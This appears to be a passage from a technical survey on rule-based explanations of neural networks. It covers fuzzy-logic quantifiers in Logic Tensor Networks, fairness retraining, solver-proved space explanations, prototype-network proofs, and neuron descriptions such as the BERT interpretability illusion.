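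| $p = 1$ | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| $p = 5$ | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed $p$, adding enough inputs that agree with the rule brings its truth value as close to 1 as one likes, even though the exception remains. The same truth value can also describe very different cases. With $p = 5$, a value of 0.60 could come from one complete failure among 100 inputs or from 100 inputs that each have a truth value of 0.60. In the second case, there is no counterexample if values above 0.5 count as true. Badreddine and colleagues similarly note that a classifier in training can get every example right with a confidence of 0.7, which leaves the truth value of its rules at 0.7.

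Inputs that make a rule true by default raise its truth value, as they would raise a plain count. The framework avoids this with guarded quantifiers, which leave out inputs that fail a yes-or-no condition. In an example from the paper, the condition is false for the first of three inputs, and the conclusion has truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With $p = 1$, the "if" version averages 1, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.83, while the guarded version averages 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.75. If every truth value is 0 or 1, the guarded average is the rule's precision.

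The user normally chooses the domain, the list of examples a quantifier ranges over, but *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) lets training influence it. The paper builds quantifiers into a language model that processes text from left to right. One quantifier tracks the highest truth value so far and another tracks the running average. Both gradually reduce the influence of earlier words, at a rate set by training. This rate started low and rose during training, so the effective domain became the last few words rather than the whole text.

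### Why queries use a larger exponent

Badreddine and colleagues mostly train with $p = 2$ and query with $p = 5$. They explain that training shouldn't usually focus on outliers, because the network would then generalise less well and tend to get stuck in a poor solution. Each input affects the weights through the formula's gradient, in proportion to its error raised to the power $p - 1$. With $p = 1$, all inputs count equally. If one input has an error of 0.9 and another an error of 0.1, the first has 9 times the influence with $p = 2$ and about 6,600 times with $p = 5$. A single mislabelled photograph could therefore dominate a training step with $p = 5$. A query can use a higher $p$ because it doesn't change the weights, and someone asking whether a rule holds usually wants to know about the exceptions.

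The exponent can also differ between rules. For rules that should have no exceptions, such as "nobody is their own friend", Badreddine and colleagues use $p = 6$ even in training. They also say that a formula written with "for every" means only that a property holds for some inputs when $p$ is low, and for most inputs when $p$ is higher.

Using the lowest truth value would be closer to a strict "every", but then only the worst input would affect the weights. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) argues that logical operations used in training should be smooth and should increase whenever any of their inputs increases. It finds that this requirement conflicts with the algebra of fuzzy logics and proposes a different logic built from operations already common in statistics and machine learning. The generalised mean is still used, for example in *SymDQN*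 (2025), which adds a Logic Tensor Network to a system that learns by trial and error.

### Smokers, friends and cancer

Badreddine and colleagues show both kinds of query in an example with 14 people, a to h in one group and i to n in another. The knowledge base, the facts and rules used in training, records who smokes (a, e, f, g, j and n) and some of the friendships. It records who has cancer (a and e) only for the first group. Its general rules include "everyone who smokes has cancer", "friendship is mutual" and "friends of smokers smoke". Each person is a list of five numbers, which training adjusts together with three small networks for "smokes", "has cancer" and "is a friend of".

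No network can fully satisfy all of this, because f and g smoke but don't have cancer. On the recorded facts for the first group, "everyone who smokes has cancer" is true of six people and false of two. Its truth value is 0.75 with $p = 1$, 0.50 with $p = 2$ and 0.24 with $p = 5$. Only two of the four smokers have cancer, so the rule's precision is 50%. The four non-smokers satisfy the rule automatically, which raises the average to 0.75. Training produced a compromise in which the truth values for f and g changed slightly and the rule about friends of smokers was only partly satisfied.

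Running n's five numbers through the "has cancer" network gives an answer about one named individual, n. The knowledge base contains no fact about whether n has cancer, but n smokes, and Badreddine and colleagues report that the trained network extended the link between smoking and cancer to the second group.

A quantified query uses the same networks on everyone. The paper tests two rules that are not in the knowledge base:

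- Everyone who has cancer smokes: $\forall x.\ C(x) \to S(x)$
- If either of two people has cancer, they are friends: $\forall x, y.\ (C(x) \vee C(y)) \to F(x, y)$

For the first rule, one combines the truth values for cancer and smoking for each of the 14 people, then aggregates the results with $p = 5$. For example, a person with 0.9 for cancer and 0.8 for smoking contributes 1 − 0.9 + 0.72 = 0.82. The second rule covers all 196 ordered pairs of people. During training, the truth value of the first rule moved towards 1 and that of the second towards 0. The recorded facts fit this outcome, since a and e both smoke, and a has cancer but is not friends with c.

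However, the first rule doesn't follow from the knowledge base, which allows i, who doesn't smoke, to have cancer. Another network could therefore satisfy the knowledge base equally well and break the rule. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes inference in Logic Tensor Networks as computing the truth value of a sentence under a single interpretation, which here means one set of trained weights. This is appropriate for explaining the trained network, but it doesn't show what the knowledge base implies.

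Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate the difference by asking whether "A or B" implies A. All ten of their training runs started with A and B at 0 and ended with both at 1, so querying the results would wrongly suggest that A follows. They then searched for a solution that keeps "A or B" above 0.95 and makes A as false as possible, and found A = 0 and B = 1. This counterexample is another way of satisfying the knowledge base, not another input. If the search finds no counterexample, they assume that the implication holds, although the search may have missed one.

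### Adding a failed query to the training

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, use queries to correct a network as well as describe it. They first train the network, save its weights and compute the truth value of each rule the user wants it to obey. If a rule's value is below the user's threshold, they add the rule to the knowledge base and continue training from the saved weights. They also use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to look for problems the user didn't think to query. They repeat the cycle until the user is satisfied.

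Wagner and d'Avila Garcez applied the method to data on income, credit risk and recidivism, using two measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires similar average predictions for each group. Disparate impact is the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions, which is often required to be at least 80%. They report that their networks satisfied both measures with accuracy comparable to or better than that of other methods. On average, accuracy was 7.1% higher than with an earlier way of building fairness into a neural network. The revised network doesn't need a person's sex or race to make a prediction, because only the training rules use them.

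Their paper prints a different formula for "for every", a generalised mean of the truth values instead of the errors. Badreddine and colleagues use that formula for "there is", since it approaches the highest value as $p$ grows. With $p = 5$, it would give the rule with one exception in 100 a truth value of 0.998 instead of 0.60. This may be only a slip in the text, but anyone who used the printed formula and raised $p$ to make a fairness rule stricter would make it more lenient.

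Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques applied on Biomedical use case*, present the same cycle as a way to predict violence among psychiatric inpatients, although the data come from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They queried whether the network treated black and white people in the same risk category alike. The query's truth value was about 0.5 for people at medium risk, and the network predicted bad behaviour more often for the protected group. They found no significant difference at very low or very high risk. They report smaller disparities and high accuracy after retraining with the queries as constraints, but refer to the 2021 fairness paper and an online notebook for the measurements.

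The value of 0.5 would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose the query is that one person gets the prediction if and only if the other does, with "if and only if" computed as two "if" statements joined by "and". Two people with identical predictions of 0.5 would get a truth value of only 0.56, while identical predictions near 0 or 1 would get almost 1. Medium-risk groups would therefore score badly even under equal treatment, and retraining on the rule would push predictions toward 0 or 1 as well as toward each other. Bennetot and colleagues confirmed the disparity separately with SHAP, which makes their conclusion more credible.

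*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) proposes extending this approach to large networks, with queries and revisions expressed in human-readable concepts. In any version of the cycle, retraining changes what a rule's truth value means. Before retraining, it describes what the network learned without the rule. Afterwards, a high value on the training data mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so a fair test needs held-out data.

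### When one exception matters

One objection to averaging is that a rule with a counterexample is false, however high its average. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) explains that standard fuzzy logic interprets "for every" as the greatest lower bound of the truth values, which for a finite list is the lowest value. The rule with 99 successes and one failure would therefore get 0. A user who sees only the average, 0.99, may never look for the input that refutes the rule.

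Badreddine and colleagues reply that real data contain exceptions, so strict truth is often unattainable. Strict truth is also uninformative, because "everyone who smokes has cancer" would get 0 whether two smokers were exceptions or all of them were. This reply seems right for a rule about people. The link between smoking and cancer is a tendency, and a record may be wrong, so it is more useful to know how common the exceptions are. Precision shows this more plainly than a generalised mean does.

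The reply is much weaker for a rule about a network's own output. A trained classifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same photograph, so if it labels a picture with wheels "boat", that is a fact about the network, not noise in the data. The exception might still be an error if an annotator saw wheels that aren't there, but someone can check that. An engineer who relies on a rule having no exceptions needs the strict reading, and a person who has been treated unfairly may need it too. Bennetot and colleagues suggest that a larger $p$ moves a fairness rule from parity between groups towards fairness to individuals, but at any fixed $p$, a large enough group can still hide the unfair treatment of one person.

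Users don't have to choose one reading. The framework computes a truth value for every input before it aggregates the values, so it could report the lowest one, and the input that produced it, next to the average with almost no extra computation. The user could then look at that input and decide whether it has a bad label or shows a real failure.

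## Space explanations: rules proved for every input in a region

A rule's lowest truth value over a list of examples shows whether any of them breaks it, but an input outside the list still could. Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to find exceptions to anchors. A solver can also prove that a rule has no exceptions, even among infinitely many inputs.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

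Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden neurons are ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The score for class A is $h_1 + h_2$ and the score for class B is $h_1 - h_2$. The network outputs the class with the higher score, or B if the scores are tied. For the input (0.6, 0.3), $h_1$ is 0.9 and $h_2$ is 0.3, so A scores 1.2, B scores 0.6, and the output is A.

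Suppose someone claims that $x_1 = 0.6$ is enough for A, whatever the value of $x_2$. To test this, we give the solver four constraints:

1. The condition holds: $x_1 = 0.6$.
2. Both inputs lie within their ranges.
3. The hidden neurons and scores follow the equations above.
4. The output is not A: the score for A is at most the score for B.

The two scores differ by $2h_2$, so the fourth constraint requires $h_2$ to be zero, which means $x_1$ is at most $x_2$. But $x_1$ is 0.6 and $x_2$ can't exceed 0.5, so no input satisfies all four constraints, and the claim is true for every possible $x_2$. If the claim were instead that $x_2 = 0.3$ is enough, the solver could return the counterexample (0.1, 0.3), where both scores are 0.4 and the output is B.

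*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes how repeated checks of this kind produce a sufficient reason. The procedure starts with all features fixed at their values in one input and tries to free them one at a time. A feature stays free if the solver proves that the output can't change. Here, the procedure frees $x_2$ and keeps $x_1$ fixed at 0.6.

In larger networks, the solver may have to consider two cases for every ReLU, one where it passes its value on and one where it outputs zero. With $n$ neurons, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that such verification problems are NP-complete, so it proves sufficiency on a smaller, simplified network, built so that the result also holds for the original.

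### From one input to a region

Fixing $x_1$ at 0.6 covers infinitely many inputs, but they all lie on one line. The rule doesn't apply to an input with $x_1 = 0.61$. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow the condition to be any formula $\varphi$ over the inputs, as long as it guarantees the class:

$$\forall x \in F.\ \varphi(x) \to f(x) = c$$

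Here $F$ is the whole input space, and $\varphi$ is called a space explanation. It is a class rule in the strict sense, and its region is the set of all inputs that satisfy $\varphi$.

To find such a formula, they start from one input and use Craig interpolation. Let $P$ and $Q$ be formulas that can't both be true. A Craig interpolant is a formula $I$ that follows from $P$, contradicts $Q$, and uses only variables that occur in both. Here, $P$ describes the chosen input, and $Q$ contains the network, the ranges of the inputs and the statement that the output is not $c$. $I$ is true of the chosen input because it follows from $P$. It also contradicts $Q$, so the network outputs $c$ for every input in those ranges that satisfies $I$. The only variables in $P$ are input features, so $I$ can't contain variables for hidden neurons.

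For the small network, $P$ is "$x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$", which implies that $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0.3$, while $Q$ implies that $x_1 - x_2 \leq 0$. The contradiction between these inequalities is the proof, which yields several interpolants. A narrow one is $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0.3$. The most general one is $x_1 - x_2 > 0$, which covers every input that the network assigns to A. Neither formula specifies the original input. The table compares them with rules that restrict each feature separately.

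| Condition for output A | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ (the input itself) | 0% (a point) |
| $x_1 = 0.6$ (one feature fixed, the other free) | 0% (a line) |
| $0.5 < x_1 \leq 0.7$ (an interval) | 29% |
| $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0.3$ (cautious interpolant) | 10% |
| $x_1 > x_2$ (most general interpolant) | 50% |

A rule that sets separate limits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot express "$x_1$ is greater than $x_2$". Labbaf and colleagues claim the ability to express such relations as their main advantage over earlier methods, whose regions are always points, lines or boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Interpolation can also start from an existing explanation instead of a single input, and the new region always contains the old one.

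*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) had already used interpolants to explain networks, adapting them to statistical inference. The resulting explanations are short and often precise, but they are not proved.

### Heart attacks, obesity and digits

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three small networks. The first predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features and has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The second sorts people into seven levels of obesity using 15 features and has three hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. The third recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has one hidden layer of 200 neurons. With an interpolation algorithm that favours general formulas, computing an explanation took on average 0.04 seconds for the heart attack network, 0.30 seconds for the obesity network and about 10 seconds for the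 digit network.

For the heart-attack network, interpolation was compared with two methods that treat features separately. A feature counts as relaxed if the rule no longer fixes it to its original value.

| | Features relaxed | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix some features, free the rest | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Widen the fixed features to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
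| Interpolate from the input | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolate from the intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

(The last row apparently leaves out the solver calls that found the intervals.)

The share of relaxed features is a poor measure of a region's size. In the small network, the interval rule and the cautious interpolant both relax both features, but the interval rule covers three times as much of the input space. Labbaf and colleagues don't report volumes, but they did check whether one region contained another. Interpolating from the input consistently gave a region that overlapped with the interval region without containing it. Only interpolating from the intervals gave strictly larger regions. The experiments therefore show that interpolation can enlarge an existing explanation. They don't show by how much, or that a region built directly from the input is larger than a box.

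The choice of algorithm also greatly affects how general the rules are and how large their formulas become. The most conservative algorithm relaxed no features on any of the three datasets, so its rules covered only the original input. The most general algorithm's formulas for digits averaged 67,331 equations and inequalities, compared with 209 for the next most general.

Removing unnecessary conditions makes a formula shorter and can enlarge its region. On the heart-attack network, exhaustive removal shortened one algorithm's formulas from 51.0 conditions to 3.8 but increased the time from 0.04 seconds to 17. A doctor might be able to read a formula that short, although one condition can still combine many features. On the other two networks, exhaustive removal exceeded the two-hour limit for the dataset.

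Another way to get a readable result is to fix all but two features and find the relation between those two. One plot links a high risk of heart attack to increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues cite this as a relation that resembles the real world, but doctors normally regard high blood pressure as the danger. The proof doesn't show whether the relation makes medical sense, because it covers only the network's behavior for patients who share the fixed values.

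### Using the neurons' states to reach deeper networks

Labbaf and colleagues found that their method slowed down considerably as they added layers. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues reduce the number of cases by first running the chosen input through the network and recording which ReLUs are active, that is, which pass on a positive value. They use this information in two ways.

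One use of the recorded neuron states is to guide the solver, which tries each neuron's recorded state before the alternative. This changes only the order of the search, so the proof still covers all cases.

The second is to fix the neurons in their recorded states, which removes the alternatives. The simplified network is correct only for inputs that put the neurons in the same states, so those states become extra conditions in the rule. For the input (0.6, 0.3) in the small network, both neurons are active, so the extra conditions are $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 > 0$. Every input that satisfies them gets A, so fixing the neurons loses no generality here. In other networks, inputs in the same class may produce many combinations of states, and the rule then covers only those that produce the recorded combination.

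A hybrid version makes a small change to the input that causes the network to output a different class, and fixes only the neurons whose state stays the same. The neurons it leaves unfixed are those most likely to matter at the boundary between the two classes.

Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons for traffic signs, small colour photographs and digits, and with up to eight layers for the two medical datasets. They explained 100 inputs for each network, allowing 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The original method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone was a clear improvement. Fixing all the neurons was usually fastest for medical data and traffic signs. It ran out of time on some deeper networks for photographs and digits, where the hybrid did better. VeriX, an established tool that frees features one at a time, was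 much slower on images but slightly faster on the heart-attack data.

On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, fixing all neurons unexpectedly gave larger regions, each containing the corresponding region from the guided method. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler constraints make it easier for interpolation to generalise. Interpolation doesn't search for the largest valid region, so restricting the problem can still produce a larger one. This comparison used a cautious algorithm. With more general algorithms, neither region often contained the other.

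The formulas are far too long to read, at up to tens or hundreds of megabytes each, while VeriX's take a few kilobytes. Kolárik and colleagues argue that people can still interpret them, because other programs can turn a formula into a picture within seconds. For digits, the picture shows how much one can darken the pixels together without leaving the region. But it shows only one point of the region, so a viewer still doesn't know the rule.

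### Making each check cheaper

Other researchers have recently kept the simpler rules, which fix some features and free the rest, while trying to reduce the solver's work. Gomes and colleagues first calculate a range of possible values for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the feature being tested can be freed without calling the solver.

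In the small network, fixing $x_1$ at 0.7 and freeing $x_2$ gives a score between 1.1 and 1.7 for A and between 0.4 and 1.0 for B. These ranges don't overlap, which proves that A always wins. With $x_1 = 0.6$, the ranges are 0.9 to 1.5 and 0.4 to 1.0, which overlap although we know that A always wins. This happens because the method calculates each range separately, without accounting for $x_2$ affecting both scores at once. It must therefore call the solver, but the ranges are still useful because they show that both ReLUs are always active, so the solver has no cases to split.

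For a network with six layers of 12 neurons that recognises digits from 64 features, this reduced the total time for 180 explanations by 89%, from 3,505 seconds to 376. For a network with six layers of eight neurons and 784 inputs, the time for 20 explanations fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513. The solver took only 0.13 seconds of that, and other steps took the rest, although Gomes and colleagues describe their method's overhead as minimal. On several smaller networks, the overhead made the method slower than the original.

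Queiroz and colleagues split the range of a feature in half and check each half separately. A rule holds for the full range exactly when it holds for both halves, and within one half, some ReLUs may always be active or always output zero. For networks with four layers of 16 neurons, splitting three features reduced the time by 40% and 37% on two of the five datasets, but increased it by 35% on a third. Splitting never helped for two-layer networks. They chose the features to split at random, so a better choice might give more consistent gains. In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) instead wrote the same network with fewer variables and constraints, which saved up to 16% of the total time on two-layer networks.

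All of these methods keep the guarantee. Their gains are useful, but they are for networks of up to a few dozen neurons, where a single explanation could already take minutes.

### Prototypes instead of pixels

Even a short proved rule about an image may be hard to use if it lists pixels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, prove rules about the internal features of networks that classify images by comparing them with prototypes. A prototype is a stored internal representation of part of a training image. An encoder turns a new image into a grid of representations of its parts. The network then records each prototype's similarity to its closest match in the grid, and a linear layer turns these similarities into class scores.

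In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. We can call these "emperor beak", "emperor neck patch", "black back and white belly", "royal beak" and "royal crest", although the prototypes in a real network don't come with names. One image has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, in that order, which give 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". The usual explanation, limited to the strongest prototype, is that the image shows a royal beak. But another image could also have a similarity of 8 for the royal beak, with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. "Emperor" would then win by 137 to 115, so that similarity to the royal beak doesn't guarantee that the network will choose "royal".

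To find out how many prototypes are enough, Soria and colleagues add them in order of similarity. After each addition, they give all remaining similarities the values that most favour another class, within the limits that the explanation implies. Here, the second prototype is the neck patch, with a similarity of 3. The other three can't exceed 3, because the explanation always includes the highest similarities. In the worst case, "royal" still wins by 95 to 81, so two prototypes are sufficient. This check needs only arithmetic, not a solver. Two other versions use the distances between prototypes to limit the remaining similarities. Their explanations consist of pairs, each made up of a grid cell and a prototype.

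The results on real datasets are much harder to read. The table shows the average number of prototypes in the first version and the average number of pairs in the second, which uses the triangle inequality.

| | Prototypes, all images | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 6.2 | none in sample |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of photographs) | 41.4 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
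| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 896.6 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Cars | 24.9 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

An explanation with six or seven pairs might be useful, but one with 671 wouldn't be. For wrongly classified birds, the explanation contains every possible pair and so rules nothing out. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain. They regard the sizes as a finding about prototype networks rather than a fault of their method, and conclude that claims about the interpretability of these networks need qualification.

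That seems right, but they also write that nearly all of the original explanations, which show the ten strongest prototypes, are misleading. Their evidence is that the average number of prototypes needed is above ten on every dataset except digits. An average above ten doesn't mean that nearly all explanations need more than ten, especially for correctly classified cars, where the average is only 12.3. The proof also has to cover every combination of similarities within the limits, including ones that no photograph produces, so some explanations may need fewer prototypes for real images.

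### What the proof is worth

Unlike an anchor, a proved rule has a precision of 100% under every distribution over the input space, since there are no exceptions for any distribution to favour. That is a real advantage for someone who must defend a rule against an opponent looking for counterexamples. (One qualification is that Kolárik and colleagues' solver reasons about exact real numbers, while computers round them, so an input very close to the boundary could in principle get a different output.)

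Coverage still depends on where the inputs come from. Labbaf and colleagues write that their explanations often cover many sample points at once, but they compare relaxed features, formula lengths and containment. Judging whether a rule is general in practice also requires knowing what share of held-out patients or images falls inside its region, because a region can extend in all 784 dimensions and contain no other real digit. The rule must also hold for unrealistic inputs, as in the boxes of Con_spec, so a single patient record that could never occur can force it to exclude many realistic ones.

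The networks are also small. One of the largest that Kolárik and colleagues explained in their main experiments, a traffic-sign network with 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, has roughly 190,000 weights. They also tried layers of 200 neurons, but more of the methods then ran out of time. AlexNet has over 300 times as many weights as the traffic-sign network, and the language model Llama 3 8B has about 40,000 times as many.

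Methods can handle larger networks by accepting a weaker result or proving less. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of its kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical. It uses approximate ranges, as Gomes and colleagues do before calling the solver, so the features it keeps are provably sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. Soria and colleagues also work with ResNets and similar networks, but their proof covers only the steps after the encoder has processed the image. These steps, the comparison with prototypes and the final layer, are simple enough to handle with arithmetic. The proof does not explain why the encoder found a particular feature, such as a beak, in the image.

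## Neuron descriptions: rules inferred from the strongest examples

To explain why an encoder finds a beak in an image, one has to know what its individual neurons respond to. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and people say that the neuron fires when this number is above some threshold. A typical description is a short label, such as "this neuron detects dates". The label doesn't look like a formula, but it makes a universal claim in two directions: the neuron fires on every input that contains a date, and it fires on nothing else. If $D(x)$ means "x contains a date", $a(x)$ is the activation and $t$ is the threshold, the claim is

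$$\forall x \in B.\ D(x) \leftrightarrow a(x) > t$$

The left-to-right direction is a class rule with "the neuron fires" in place of the network's output, and the right-to-left direction is its converse. If a date doesn't make the neuron fire, the class rule is false, and if the neuron fires on a sentence that contains no date, the converse is false. The threshold $t$ matters as much as $B$, because a neuron might fire only on dates if $t$ is high and on all kinds of numbers if $t$ is low.

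### Ten sentences out of ten thousand

Researchers usually get such a label by running a dataset through the network, sorting the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looking for something the top ten or twenty have in common. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences, of which 400 contain a date, and the neuron fires on 500 sentences, of which only 100 contain a date. If the ten sentences that activate it most strongly all contain dates, "dates" looks like a perfect label, even though the neuron doesn't fire on three quarters of the sentences with dates, and four fifths of the sentences it does fire on have no date.

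The top ten sentences can't reveal the dates the neuron misses, because they include only sentences on which it fires. They could reveal that it also fires on sentences without dates, but only if such a sentence produced one of the ten highest activations. No one has read the other 490 sentences on which the neuron fires.

Strong activations have the largest individual effect on later layers, so a label that fits them may still be useful. But its wording should make clear that it describes only strong activations, because "fires most strongly on dates" is a much weaker claim than "detects dates".

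### Compositional explanations

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the short label with a formula and gave it a score. They built on an earlier method, NetDissect, which finds the single annotated concept that best matches a neuron. Their own method also tries combinations with "and", "or" and "not". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the formula is true by the number where at least one of these holds:

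$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\,n \text{ fires on } x \,\wedge\, L(x)\,]}{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\,n \text{ fires on } x \,\vee\, L(x)\,]}$$

The score is 1 if the two-way rule has no exceptions on the dataset, and counterexamples in either direction lower it. For the invented date neuron, it is 100 out of 800, or 0.125. The score excludes inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire and the formula is false, which are the default cases that inflate a plain count.

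Mu and Andreas examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. A neuron in such a layer has a separate activation for each part of the image, so the "inputs" in the formula are pixels. Annotations show which of 1,105 concepts apply to each pixel. They set the threshold so that each neuron fired on 0.5% of pixels, and used beam search to look for the best formula, as Anchors does.

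The average score was 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase is expected, because a higher limit still allows shorter formulas and the search picks whichever formula scores best on the same images. NetDissect labels one neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same neuron also includes baseball fields, tennis courts and several other kinds of sports ground, excludes football fields and railings, and scores 0.17. That is clearly a better description, but if the formula and the neuron picked out equally many pixels, a score of 0.17 would mean that the formula matched only 29% of the neuron's pixels, and a score of 0.099 would mean 18%.

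Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 neurons. They judged that 69% of them had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Some meaningful combinations stood for a concept that had no annotation of its own. For example, "cradle or bus or fire escape" seems to stand for vertical rails.

A high score isn't always informative either. A second experiment used a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and counted any activation above zero as firing. One neuron's formula scored 0.586, far above the scores of the image neurons. The formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must be true of most pairs. A formula that is true of nearly every input will overlap heavily with any neuron that fires on most inputs. Mu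 and Andreas call this neuron's role unclear.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that they didn't validate whether the explanations are true to the model. They did use the formulas to construct inputs that changed the network's predictions as expected, which is some evidence, but only for the neurons they targeted.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first algorithm guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula of a given length and form, in about the time that beam search takes. When concepts overlapped, as "car" and "white" do on a white car, 10% to 40% of the earlier beam-search formulas were not the highest-scoring ones available. The guarantee covers only the score on the annotated dataset, so the highest-scoring formula may still describe the neuron poorly or fail on other images. It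 also applies only to the chosen range of activations, commonly the top 0.5%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates the score for other ranges too, so weaker activations can have their own formulas.

### Neuron 221

The best-known warning about top examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model from 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without training it further. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a sample of sentences from online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence by 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

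On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. On the first Wikipedia collection, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone using only one of the three datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

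To find out how common this was, they asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the strongest examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction (a sum of all 768 activations with random weights), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were random or the strongest examples.

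| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one found a pattern | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither found a pattern | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Average number of sentences that fit the pattern | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top examples are real, in the sense that random sentences rarely show them. But they appear as often in the top examples for random directions as in those for neurons, so finding one is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This figure is less reliable than the others, because the counts for the separate datasets total only 25 sets of sentences, one per neuron, and it is unclear from the paper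 how many neurons the annotators saw on more than one dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. BERT represents the four datasets so differently that a simple linear classifier can usually identify which one a sentence comes from. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar representations. If a neuron's strongest example is about a song, its neighbours probably are too, and several of them will be in the top ten even if the neuron has nothing to do with songs. The third is that the annotators differed, with some finding nearly three times as many patterns per set as others. A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top examples. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the strongest examples for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions accounted for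 48% of all the top examples. However, the illusion persisted without these questions.

Combining the datasets would not have solved the problem. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, one dataset's ten strongest sentences all activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other. The top ten of the combined data would then come entirely from that dataset and would not show the other dataset's pattern.

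Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that uses every level of activation. They sorted each dataset into five groups, from the weakest activations to the strongest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of the combinations of neuron and word. It happened for 23% to 30% within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four at once. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, since a steady trend would almost never appear in all four datasets by chance. So some neurons have a consistent relation to a word, but most of the relations that hold in one dataset fail in another. Under the two-way rule, "dates" might be roughly true of neuron 221 if $B$ is a collection of Wikipedia passages and false if $B$ includes novels.

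### Testing machine-written descriptions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the description alone and measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real values. For each neuron, they used five passages that contained its strongest activations and five random ones.

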